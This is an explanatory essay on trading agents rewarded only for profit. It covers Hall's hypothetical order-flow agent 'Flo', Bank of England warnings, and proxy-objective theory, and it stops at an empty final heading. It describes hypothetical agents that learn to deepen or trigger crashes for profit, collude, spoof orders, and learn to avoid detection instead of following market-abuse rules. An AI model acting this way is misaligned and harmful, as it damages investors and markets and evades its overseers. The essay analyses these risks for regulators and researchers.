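# Trading Agents Rewarded Only for Profit, and the Crashes and Political Shocks They Can Worsen

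## What a trading agent is told to maximise, and what that leaves out

A trading agent is a computer program that chooses what to buy and sell in a financial market and places the orders itself. Some agents follow rules that a programmer wrote, while others learn from past prices or by trial and error. An agent that learns by trial and error is trained to maximise a number called its *reward*. The reward is usually profit or something close to it, because owners mostly want their agents to make money, and money is easy to count.

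Companies raise capital in the same market where a trading agent operates, and pension funds sell shares there to pay pensions. Both are worse off if prices swing for no good reason, but a reward based only on profit does not measure that harm. An agent with that reward might deepen a crash because it sells when everyone else is selling. It might also learn in training that crashes are profitable. Telling these failures apart requires knowing something about how the agents work and how orders change prices.

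### From observation to order to profit

*Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of public research on AI investing, describes how such a system works in steps. The system makes a forecast from the information available at the time, uses the forecast to choose a position, and places orders to reach that position, which then earns a return after all costs. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, gives the example of a currency dealer. The dealer's system takes in market data, the dealer's own holdings, and a signal that a language model extracts from news. A second layer of models predicts prices and estimates what a trade will cost. Algorithms then decide how, where and when to trade, and separate controls block any order that breaks limits on price, size or total position.

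An agent's *policy* maps what it observes to what it does. The simplest policy is a fixed rule, such as "sell if the price falls 5% below the purchase price", and anyone who reads the rule can work out what the agent will do. *Bridging Econometrics and AI* (2025) describes supervised learning as fitting a relation between inputs and known answers. A developer might supply years of trading data in which each minute is labelled with the price one minute later. The trained model then forecasts prices, but somebody still has to write the rule that turns a forecast into an order.

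Reinforcement learning produces the orders directly. The agent observes the state of the market, buys, sells or holds, receives a reward and goes round again, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), which gives the example of a trader learning from realised profit how to place orders, defines the goal as finding the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

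$$E\,[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\,]$$

Here r_0 is the reward at the first step, r_1 the reward at the next and so on, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the sequences of events that the policy and its surroundings produce together. If the market reacts to the agent's trades, that reaction affects the rewards being summed, so the agent can raise its reward by moving prices in its favour as well as by predicting them.

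*Q-learning* is a common way to pursue the goal. As *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) explains, the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run reward from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation.

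Fully autonomous agents are uncommon in professional markets. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, reports that machine learning is widespread in algorithmic trading but that people still design the approvals around it. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in November that traders still expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. Retail investors have adopted agents sooner. Zhu and Cai cite a July 2026 filing in which the brokerage Robinhood counted nearly 100,000 accounts opened for AI agents, with more than $100 million in them. That averages a little over $1,000 per account, far too little for any one account to move a large market.

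### How an order moves a price

An exchange keeps an *order book* for each asset, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet taken up. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, print this one:

| Offers to buy (bids) | Offers to sell (asks) |
|---|---|
| 18 shares at $585.33 | 200 shares at $585.94 |
| 18 at $585.32 | 200 at $585.98 |
| 150 at $585.10 | 200 at $586.10 |
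| 5 at $585.05 | 300 at $586.89 |
| 300 at $585.01 | 50 at $586.95 |

Each entry consists of *limit orders*, offers to trade at the stated price or better. The gap between the best bid and the best ask, here 61 cents, is the *spread*, and the point halfway between them is the mid-price. A *market order* accepts the best price available at once. A market order to sell 200 shares would take the 18 at the top, the next 18, then 150, then 5, and 9 of the 300 at $585.01. The best bid would drop by 32 cents, which is the order's *price impact*. A market order to buy 200 shares would have used up only the first line of asks and raised the best ask by 4 cents. *Liquidity* is the ease of trading a large amount without moving the price much, and at that moment it was better for buyers than for sellers.

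An order can move the price even if nobody trades against it. The survey *Limit Order Books* (2010) reports measurements in which a limit order had, on average, about a quarter of the impact of a market order of the same size. Traders also cancel limit orders constantly. The hour of exchange data that Balch and colleagues used contains 41,554 new limit orders and 38,791 full or partial cancellations. An agent can therefore move a price by trading, or by placing an order and then cancelling it.

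How much an agent gains or loses from a price move depends on what it holds. *Leverage* means trading with borrowed money. A fund that adds $900 million of loans to $100 million of its own loses a fifth of its own money when its shares fall by 2%. *Short selling* means selling a borrowed asset and buying it back later. Someone who borrows a share, sells it at $100 and buys it back at $80 keeps $20, less costs. An *option* gives its holder the right to trade at a price fixed in advance. A put option is a right to sell. If the fixed price is x and the market price at expiry is p, it pays max(x − p, 0), so a put at $100 pays $30 if the share ends at $70 and nothing if it ends above $100. Short sellers and put holders therefore make money from a crash. Option sellers take the opposite position to option holders, with what *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle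 Portfolios* (2026) describes as "frequent small gains but occasional large losses".

### What the profit pays for

According to the AFM, capital markets serve the wider economy by spreading risk, steering capital to its most productive use and forming prices that reflect what people know. Trading for profit usually helps with these functions, so profit is a natural thing to reward. A trader who works out that a share is worth $110 buys it at $100, which pushes the price towards $110. A dealer earns the spread by standing ready to buy and sell, which lets others trade when they need to. A speculator who sells a put to a pension fund takes on a risk the fund did not want.

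The reward measures only the agent's profit. Zhu and Cai write the net return on a portfolio as holdings times the returns on the assets, less fees, spread, price impact, delay, financing and charges specific to the trading venue. Price impact here is only what the agent pays for moving the price against itself, and the formula leaves out the cost to everyone else. Adjusting the reward for risk does not add that cost, because the usual adjustments penalise swings in the agent's own returns, and an agent that holds puts can profit while the market crashes.

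Some rewards leave out even more. *DeepSeekMath Meets Order Book* (2026) trains a supervised network to turn ten measures of the imbalance between buy and sell orders into forecasts over several horizons, then freezes it. A reinforcement-learning agent receives these forecasts along with its own last action. Its reward is the change in the mid-price after it acts, scaled by a factor that depends on the spread. If the market responded to its orders, the agent could increase its reward by pushing the price as well as by forecasting it.

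The same gap exists for the firms that own the agents. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) warns that firms' private incentives to use AI agents may leave out harm to others, including markets "more prone to sharp movements". The committee found little evidence, however, that firms were yet using advanced AI in core trading. *Monsters in the deep?*, by committee member Hall (2024), had already explored how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. Some profit is hard to connect with any service. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research on AI speculators that could gain by manipulating positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. All this is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good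 one when people make it a target.

### Risk from outside and risk from within

If an agent is too small to affect prices, its reward can ignore the state of the market without doing harm. Ignoring it becomes a problem when the agent's trades, alone or together with similar trades, change what happens next. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) distinguish *exogenous* risk, which comes from shocks outside the financial system, from *endogenous* risk, which comes from shocks that the system generates and amplifies itself. A roulette player faces exogenous risk because no bet changes where the ball lands, while a poker player faces endogenous risk because the outcome depends on what the other players do. Risk managers mostly treat markets like roulette, which Danielsson and Shin think is harmless in calm periods but badly wrong in a crisis.

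Danielsson and Shin illustrate this with London's Millennium Bridge, which opened to pedestrians on 10 June 2000, began to sway violently almost at once, and was then closed for over 18 months. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, and when thousands of people walk at random, these pushes should cancel out. But when the bridge moved, everyone on it adjusted their stance at the same moment, which moved it further. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then grew sharply when ten more were added. On a bridge or in a market, the effect requires people to react to their surroundings in the same way and to change those surroundings by reacting. Danielsson and Shin accept the roulette view as adequate where traders hold diverse positions.

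A forced sale shows how the loop works. Suppose the lender to the fund with $1 billion of shares, $900 million of it borrowed, requires the fund's own money to make up at least a tenth of the total. Bad news then lowers the share price by 2%. The shares are now worth $980 million and the fund's own stake is $80 million, enough for only $800 million of shares, so the fund must sell $180 million worth. If this sale pushes the price down by another 1%, the remaining shares lose $8 million, the stake shrinks to $72 million, and the fund must sell another $72 million worth, even though there has been no further news.

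With one fund, each round of sales is smaller than the last, and the selling eventually stops. If three such funds hold the same shares, and each dollar sold moves the price by the same amount as before, the first round lowers the price by 3% instead of 1%. Each fund must then sell another $216 million, more than it sold in the first round.

Danielsson and Shin trace this loop in the 1998 crisis around Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund (a private investment fund that often borrows heavily). Its success had drawn imitators into the same trades. When some of them began to get out, prices moved against the rest, lenders demanded more cash, and the forced sales moved prices again. In a milder recent case, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, cites market intelligence that hedge funds reducing their leverage contributed to a rise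 in French government bond yields, with limited effects elsewhere.

### Three relations between an agent and a shock

A *shock* is a sudden financial or political event that moves prices and that a trading agent's model treats as coming from outside. Suppose an agent holds puts on a share, and also owns some of the shares, when bad news breaks. A fixed rule makes it sell the shares as the price drops, which deepens the fall. This is *unwitting amplification*, because nothing in the agent's design or training rewarded it for deepening the fall. It is *learned amplification* if training taught the agent to sell more at such moments because the extra fall raised the value of the puts by more than the cost of selling. The agent is *causing a shock* if it buys its puts on a quiet day and then sells heavily to start a fall that would not otherwise have happened.

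An agent that amplifies price moves unwittingly can learn to do so because it is profitable. FMSB describes a hypothetical case in which two dealers use reinforcement-learning agents to quote prices for corporate bonds, and the agents keep learning from their own results. An agent might treat a price move caused by its own trades as a signal, trade faster, and push the price further. This amplification is unwitting at first, but if it makes money, continued training will reinforce it, and the agent will then place the same orders because they were rewarded. In another hypothetical case, FMSB suggests that an agent might learn to place large orders and quickly cancel them because this changes its chances of completing a trade.

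Orders and prices alone, then, will often fail to show which relation holds. An investigator can read the code of an agent that follows a fixed rule, but for a learned policy needs to look at the training. Balch and colleagues compare market replay, in which an agent trades against a recording of past orders, with interactive simulation, in which it trades against other programs that respond to it. An agent trained only on a recording may well learn to sell in crashes, because prices in the recording kept falling, but it has almost no chance to learn that its own selling leads others to sell. If it later deepens a real crash, it probably does so unwittingly. This inference is weaker if the replay includes some price impact, as Balch and colleagues' version does for large orders, and it fails if the agent kept learning after it was deployed.

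An agent trained in a market that responds to its orders can learn to amplify price moves, but training it there doesn't prove that it has. A sharper test is to retrain the agent, with the same reward, in a copy of the simulation where its orders don't affect prices. If the heavy selling disappears, it was profitable because of its effect on prices. To test whether an agent caused a simulated crash, a researcher can remove the agent, repeat the run with the same random draws and see whether the crash still happens. Balch and colleagues concede that it is uncertain how realistic an artificial market is, so even if retraining shows that a reward teaches the behaviour in simulation, real traders might not react as the simulated ones did.

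Nobody can rerun a real crash, and Zhu and Cai point out that past data do not show what prices would have followed a different large trade. An investigator therefore has to rely on indirect evidence: whether the agent held a position that would gain from the fall, whether it built that position beforehand, and whether its other trades lost money on their own and made sense only alongside that position. A well-timed put option is weak evidence by itself, since an agent that had merely forecast the crash would have bought one too.

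## The Bank of England's warning about agents that profit from instability

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, set out the case against profit-seeking trading agents at the University of Exeter on 7 May 2024. The committee watches for dangers to the British financial system as a whole, and Hall calls its enemy "the forces of amplification". An unstable system makes shocks bigger instead of absorbing them. He asked whether a neural network, a program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of adjustable weights, could one day choose and carry out trading strategies by itself. He thought it could in principle, and then asked how such an agent would affect the market.

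Hall called this an extended thought experiment. He said he was describing systems that firms might build later and saw nothing like them in the market at the time. He also presented the views as his own, not the committee's.

### Failing at a goal and having the wrong one

Hall begins with two ways a model can go wrong: *model failure*, where it does not do what its developers asked, and *model misspecification*, where it does what they asked but the request was a mistake.

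Hall's example of failure comes from image recognition. In 2014 researchers altered the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and a network that had recognised the panda then identified it as a gibbon with extremely high confidence. Hall worries that a tiny change in prices, whether accidental or deliberate, could flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell" in the same way. Anyone can see from the photograph that the network is wrong, but a risk manager can't tell that from a sell signal, because the network may have found a real pattern in the prices that people have missed.

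Hall illustrates misspecification with the story of a superintelligent machine whose owner tells it to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine doesn't malfunction, but it ends up using the whole universe to make them. Hall connects this to Goodhart's law, since traders aim for returns while the public wants a stable and efficient market.

The paperclip story is an imperfect analogy for finance. The factory owner dies along with everyone else, so he has reason to regret the instruction to make paperclips. A firm whose agent makes money in a crash may not regret its instruction, in which case only people outside the firm would consider it a mistake.

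### Val, the value trader

Hall divides traders into two styles but acknowledges that real traders mix them. A value trader looks for information about economic fundamentals that the price does not yet reflect. A flow-analysis trader studies supply and demand, especially who will have to buy or sell and when. If a bond is cheap but a large holder still has a lot to sell, the value trader may buy it while the flow-analysis trader sells it. The flow-analysis trader's selling pushes the price even further from fair value.

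"Val" is Hall's name for a neural network that trades on value. Its developers train it on past prices and all readable data about fundamentals until it more or less simulates the market. Unlike a pure forecaster, Val also tracks its own risk, profit and loss, and has limits that force it out of losing positions. The developers might also refine it with human feedback, by having people choose the better of two possible actions. Hall points out that this method spares the developers from having to specify the reward exactly, but leaves them with a reward that nobody knows.

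Suppose Val works and markets stay calm for years. Val beats the human value traders, so investors move their money to it and the humans leave. Hall saw this happen in his own career. When the monthly American jobs figures came out, he used to have several trades ready and rush to send the one that fitted the news. He says no sensible person now expects to make money that way.

Prices become more accurate as Val takes over, which is good for everyone. But as more capital follows one strategy, returns shrink, and funds have to borrow more to keep them up. Hall had seen this happen. He joined the markets in the mid-1990s as a physicist with no financial experience. Long-Term Capital Management's success had every bank and fund hiring mathematicians to find similar trades, and he was there when that success ended in 1998.

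Val can fail in a crisis because its training was flawed, as with the panda, or because conditions change faster than it can adjust. Either way, its owner loses money. Its developers could let it keep learning from new data, but a network that adjusts too quickly may overwrite what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. If many firms run similar versions with similar loss limits, they may all sell together, which would hurt the whole market.

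Hall accepts that a population of Vals with different data and time horizons might be as varied as the people they replaced. His intuition is that it won't be, at least in the medium term, because once developers agree on the best design, nobody has a financial reason to back another. He also suspects that markets are varied today partly because human minds are limited. Each trader understands only part of what is going on, and different traders miss different parts.

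### Flo, the order-flow trader

"Flo" trades on flow analysis. Hall models it on a human trader who studies psychology and constraints and thinks value traders are hopelessly naive. She might work out how a trend-following fund will adjust its holdings after prices fall, or how much supply a bond auction will bring. High-frequency trading programs already do something similar over very short periods. They read the order book, send small orders to see how others respond, or detect a big institution's order and take positions in the same direction. Hall imagines Flo learning by reinforcement in a market full of other learning agents, so its policy comes to depend on how they react.

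A sudden shift in supply and demand hurts Val but can benefit Flo, because Flo has learned to predict who will be selling. Hall asks why an agent that benefits from such shifts would not act to make them more likely or larger. At the extreme, it might learn that an unstable market offers the biggest profits, which would give it an incentive to amplify any outside shock.

This example, with invented numbers, shows how training could produce this. Suppose every $180 million of selling lowers a share's price by 1%, and every $180 million of buying raises it by 1%. A fund that has borrowed heavily must sell $180 million of the shares it holds if the price falls by 2.5%. On a quiet day, Flo sells $90 million of shares short, which lowers the price by 0.5%, and then buys them back, which raises it again. Flo gains nothing from the trade and pays fees on it, so training discourages it.

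One day bad news takes the price down by 2%, not quite enough to force the fund to sell. Flo makes the same short sale. The fall reaches 2.5%, the fund has to sell, and the price drops by another 1%. When Flo buys its shares back, it pays on average about 1% less than it sold them for and makes roughly $900,000 before fees. Training now reinforces the trade, but only in this situation. The resulting policy sells heavily when the price is close to a point where somebody else must sell, and otherwise does nothing unusual.

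This is why Hall thinks Flo's incentive could stay hidden on any normal day and suddenly become visible when a shock hits. A supervisor could study a year of calm trading and find no evidence of it.

The example depends on the absence of a patient buyer. If somebody with plenty of cash thinks the bad news justified a fall of only 2%, they will buy whatever Flo sells, the fund will never reach its limit, and Flo will lose its fees. In ordinary times Val is that buyer, but in a crisis Val's own loss limits may force it to sell. Hall treats the two agents separately, but an agent like Flo seems likely to make money in a market full of agents like Val.

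Flo would also need crashes to learn from. Real ones are rare, so an agent that learned only from its own live trading would see very few. Developers can simulate as many as they like, but the simulated market may not be realistic enough to be much use.

Hall said that human traders have the same incentive to enlarge a shock, which Britain deals with through rules against market abuse. These rules make managers responsible for what their algorithms do. However, Flo's manager may not know that it has done anything wrong, since nobody instructed it to deepen a fall. Hall was cautiously optimistic about training an agent to follow the rules, but he worried that it might learn only to avoid getting caught. He also thought that agents like Flo might learn to collude without being told to.

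### Herding and incentives

People who warn about AI in markets often conflate two worries, herding and incentives, because both end with prices falling further than they should. Herding happens when many agents do the same thing at once, and none of them needs to gain from it. A crowd of Vals that sells into a falling market loses money on nearly every sale, and each owner would have been better off if the others had held on. The worry about incentives applies even to a single agent, provided that it can move the price, or prompt others to move it, and profits when it does. Herding is usually unwitting amplification, while Flo's behaviour is learned amplification, and if Flo starts the fall itself, it is causing a shock.

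The remedies differ as well. Using a wider variety of models would reduce herding but wouldn't change a Flo's incentive. A limit on the size of any one agent would restrain a large Flo but do little about ten thousand small agents with the same habits. Firms have a selfish reason to fix Val, since they bear some of the losses when the herd reverses direction. They have much less reason to fix Flo, unless they fear the regulator.

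Economic theory gives some support to both worries. In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), Andreas Uthemann and Danielsson, Shin's co-author on endogenous risk, argue that AI could either steady the financial system or destabilise it. The outcome depends on how severe the shock is, what objectives people give the AI, and *strategic complementarities*, which make an action more attractive as more people take it. An investor who expects others to hold their shares in a crisis does best by holding too, but one who expects them to sell wants to sell first. Fast agents might settle on either course much sooner than people would, which is why Danielsson and Uthemann expect future crises to be more intense.

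AI could help under their argument, but not under Hall's description of Flo. An agent that invests for the long term and isn't forced to sell could stop a panic by buying. The agent's objective matters a great deal, but so does how much its owner has borrowed.

### From one member's speech to the committee's position

The committee took up Hall's argument in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025). It said that firms may lack the information or incentives to consider how their actions affect the system, and called such firms "outcome agnostic" from the system's perspective. An agent rewarded only for profit is outcome agnostic by design.

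The committee treated herding and incentives under separate headings. It worried that many firms might use the same few models or data sets, take similar positions with borrowed money, and have to unwind them together. On incentives, it said that advanced models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit", and so act to make those events more likely. Such an agent would be trying to cause a shock, not just worsening one that began elsewhere. The executive summary leaves out the danger of agents that profit from a crisis and mentions only the danger that firms will "inadvertently" act together.

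The committee also listed ways AI could make markets safer. Better risk management might leave fewer leveraged funds unprepared for a price move, and investment managers' holdings might become less similar if they could tailor products to each client.

Over the next year the Bank's practical work concentrated on herding. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. She wrote that tests of AI agents would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

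At the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra in June 2026, Breeden said in *Agents of change* (2026) that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from the original goals or from those of public policy. Hall's Flo pursues profit from the day it starts through the day of the crash, so its goal doesn't drift, but like the goals of Breeden's drifting agents, it differs from those of public policy, and did so from the beginning. Breeden suggested that designers might build public aims into agents' objectives. She also described simulations, run with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, that are again meant to identify features of agent design that drive herding.

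At the same forum, the economist Itay Goldstein said that algorithms can coordinate on bubbles that lead to crashes, as quoted in Euronext's *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet*. Hall returned to the subject in November. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports him as saying that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

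Two weeks later the committee published its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, in which the Bank of England says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control both individual agents and groups of them. The report's summary does not tie those incidents to trading. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the committee thought harm could arise even if each system followed its intended objectives. That would be true of Flo, but Business Quarter describes harm from many agents responding to similar information or interacting across firms, which is closer to herding.

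Herding is probably easier to study. A researcher can put copies of an agent into a simulated market and measure how often they sell together. But the researcher would find a Flo only if the simulation happened to include the kind of shock the agent had learned to profit from.

### How near the risk is

Some of the best evidence for the doubters also comes from Hall. In October 2025 he told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk at present from the use of AI in financial markets, Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He said the committee's job was to check whether the technology was growing as expected and whether there was a risk nobody had thought of. This is consistent with his speech, which was not about agents then in use.

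Firms' commercial reasons for not building a Flo make the doubters' case stronger than a simple appeal to present conditions. The Bank of England asked high-frequency firms and computer-driven hedge funds about this for its 2025 report. Their experiments suggested that no single technique generally beat the others or the strategies they already had. An autonomous agent has to decide what to trade, when and how much, while allowing for its own risk, the law and everyone else's behaviour. Learning this takes far more good data than learning only to predict prices, and in many markets the data do not exist. A trained network may also behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions, and risk managers may not know why it holds its positions.

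Firms also have a cheaper alternative, which is to use deep learning to find new trading signals and then write them into an ordinary algorithm whose behaviour they can predict. Hall understood that firms were already doing this. He also cites a survey by the Dutch regulator, which found that proprietary traders mostly used linear and logistic regression, fairly simple statistics applied to things like recent trends and the balance of the order book. Most of those traders did think that reinforcement learning was promising.

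Reports from late 2026 suggest that large firms are still reluctant to let AI decide trades by itself. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that do not allow it. The traders who told St. Clair that month that agentic trading was "a long way off" have jobs to protect, but their employers' policies seem to support their view.

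These reasons for caution mostly concern agents that lose money. They apply to Flo today because an unfamiliar network is unpredictable, but they will weaken as the tools improve. An agent that made money in simulated crashes would look commercially attractive, though the legal risk would remain. Breeden accepts that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but thinks this could change quickly. She points out that the length of software task the latest models can complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. Banks may still choose not to trust better models with their money, so this is stronger evidence of what firms could build than of what they will use.

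### What the adoption survey measures

The broadest count of agents in British finance comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey that the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority, the markets regulator. Business Quarter gives these results for the firms that answered the full survey:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
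|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Take actions within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Operate with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Operate with broad autonomy | 2% |

The shares add up to 150%, so many firms must appear in more than one row. About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, according to 凤凰网, so the 2% with broadly autonomous agents is about two firms. The firms described their own practice.

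Those two firms may not use the agents for trading. The table sorts agents by how freely they act, not by what they do, so an agent that answers customers' questions counts the same as one that sells government bonds. It also gives every firm equal weight, although one large trading firm could matter more to a market than dozens of small lenders. The 2% can't be compared with the 2% in the 2024 survey to show a trend, because the earlier figure was the share of AI uses that firms described as fully autonomous, not the share of firms.

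Fewer than one firm in ten expected to let agents execute trades within the next year. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) also reports that autonomous trading and execution remain limited. This supports the doubters, at least for 2027. But executing a trade can mean finding the best moment to carry out an order that a person has already chosen, which is very different from devising a strategy. Neither finding covers the rewards firms use to train their agents, which Hall's argument depends on.

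The survey's findings on suppliers may matter more. Third parties provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, and three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Firms that share a model might trade alike, though sharing only a cloud provider would not make them do so. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A firm that relies on such assurances without understanding the system would have trouble discovering that an agent it had bought made its largest profits in a crash.

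## The general problem: maximising a measure that omits what matters

Flo, Hall's imaginary order-flow trader, is a financial example of a problem that can arise whenever a program pursues a goal. Suppose people care about several attributes of the world, s₁ to s_L, and want to maximise some function of them all, U(s₁, …, s_L). Some attributes are hard to measure, so the agent's reward depends only on the others. A trading agent's reward might include profit but omit market stability. Profit is then a proxy objective, a measurable goal used in place of what people want.

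In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warned that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. This can happen even if the reward doesn't favour the extreme value itself, as long as moving the omitted variable gains the agent a little more of what the reward does cover.

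*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell, points out that this isn't obviously true of every objective. An agent that only has to bring its variables to ordinary values may never do anything unusual. But this possible exception offers little reassurance about a trading agent whose reward keeps rising with profit.

### When the omitted attribute falls to its minimum

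Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this worry formally in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes and gives a robot a reward that increases with only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum value. They proved that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

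Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total value of 20. Suppose the reward covers only revenue and engagement, weighted equally, and each amount can fall as low as zero. The system then ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a total value of about 14.1.

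That is worse than 20 but not disastrous, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that ending at the floor "may not even be suboptimal". A second theorem gives two conditions for unlimited harm. First, for every level of utility, the possible states that reach that level must form a *compact* set, which loosely means that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, the floor of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough. If both hold and the robot keeps optimising the same reward without limit, the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the first condition in many cases, because each further unit of a rewarded attribute becomes worth less than what the robot gives up for it.

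Markets only sometimes meet these conditions. The model assumes that attributes compete for resources, but a dealer who earns the spread in calm markets and loses money in volatile ones gains from stability. Profit competes with stability only when an agent, like Flo, can gain from price moves it helps to cause.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the harm. If the robot keeps the omitted attributes fixed, a suitable reward makes every gain in its score a real gain for the person. The person can also reward the attributes that matter most now and revise the reward as things change. This second method works only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, but a market can fall much faster than a firm can retrain an agent.

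### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in the context of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The familiar version about measures and targets came later. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate several mechanisms grouped under the law, including *extremal* and *causal* effects, both of which bear on trading.

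An extremal effect occurs when optimisation pushes a measure into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. Similarly, ordinary trading profits usually reflect a service to others, but an agent that searches for the largest possible profit may find it in a crash, where profit comes from harming others. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that such failures are hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up. An agent could therefore produce good results for years at a small scale and still fail in this way at a larger one.

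A causal effect occurs when somebody's own actions break the relation between a measure and what it indicates. A builder who uses a map of wind speeds to place windmills may put up so many that they slow the wind and make the map wrong. Traders often read a falling price as a sign of bad news. An agent that pushes the price down to profit from the fall makes the price less informative, because this fall doesn't reflect any news.

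The harm done by optimising a measure depends partly on rare, extreme cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how often the gap is very large. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how, as the gap's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, the correlation between measure and goal among the highest scores shrinks to zero and then becomes negative. The gap between trading profit and public benefit may well have a heavy tail, since crashes are rare and do enormous damage, but it would be hard to measure.

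### A worked example

Suppose every unit an agent sells lowers the price by $1. If it sells x units, it receives x dollars less for each than it would have at the original price, which costs it x² dollars. It also holds a side bet that pays $20 for every $1 the price falls. Its profit is

$$20x - x^2$$

which is largest at x = 10. The agent loses $100 on the sale, gains $200 on the bet and keeps $100. Suppose the fall also costs other people 3x² dollars, leaving aside whoever took the other side of the bet. At x = 10 they lose $300, three times what the agent earns.

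Charging the agent for that loss changes its reward to 20x − x² − 3x², or 20x − 4x², which is largest at x = 2.5. The agent then earns $43.75 before the charge, and others lose $18.75. Some harm remains because the charge stops the agent only at the point where another unit would cost others more than it would earn the agent.

Finally, suppose the developers train the agent on recorded prices, with the original reward. They subtract x² to allow for the poor price a large sale would get, but the recorded prices don't change when the agent sells. The bet therefore pays the same whatever the agent does, and selling only adds a cost, so the agent picks 0.

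### Exploiting an effect without modelling it

It would be natural to think that an agent can't exploit its effect on the market unless it has some model of that effect. For many learning agents this is wrong. *Model-free* learning estimates how much reward each action brings without predicting what the action will do to the world. Q-learning is model-free. If a Q-learning agent tries different sales in the worked example, in a market that responds, its estimates approach these values:

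| Units sold | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | $0 | $75 | $100 | $75 | $0 |

The agent learns to sell 10. It may have no representation of price impact, of the bet or of the people who lose $300, and its developers may never have thought about them. For the agent to learn this, the price fall only has to happen during training and affect the reward. An agent that "does not model" a shock may therefore still learn to profit from it.

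The way an agent learns matters much more:

| How the agent learns | What it picks | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| From replayed prices | 0 | A replay in which its sales also lower later prices |
| In a simulator that responds | 10 | Simulated buyers who push the price back up |
| By live trading | 10, after enough trials | Too few trials, or too much noise to detect the gain |
| By planning with a model of the market | 10, without a trial | A model in which its sales don't affect prices |

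If the simulator's traders push the price halfway back before the bet pays, the bet earns 10x instead of 20x and the agent sells 5 units. Live trading needs no simulated traders, but the agent's experiments then harm real people, who lose $300 each time it tries selling 10 units. Planning is the only case in the table where omitting an effect from the agent's model prevents the agent from exploiting it. A model that includes the effect removes that protection, and the planner can then choose a harmful sale that nobody has ever tried. Training on replayed prices also no longer protects the market if the agent keeps learning after deployment, because its most profitable sale then rises from 0 to 10 units.

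### Predictions that change what they predict

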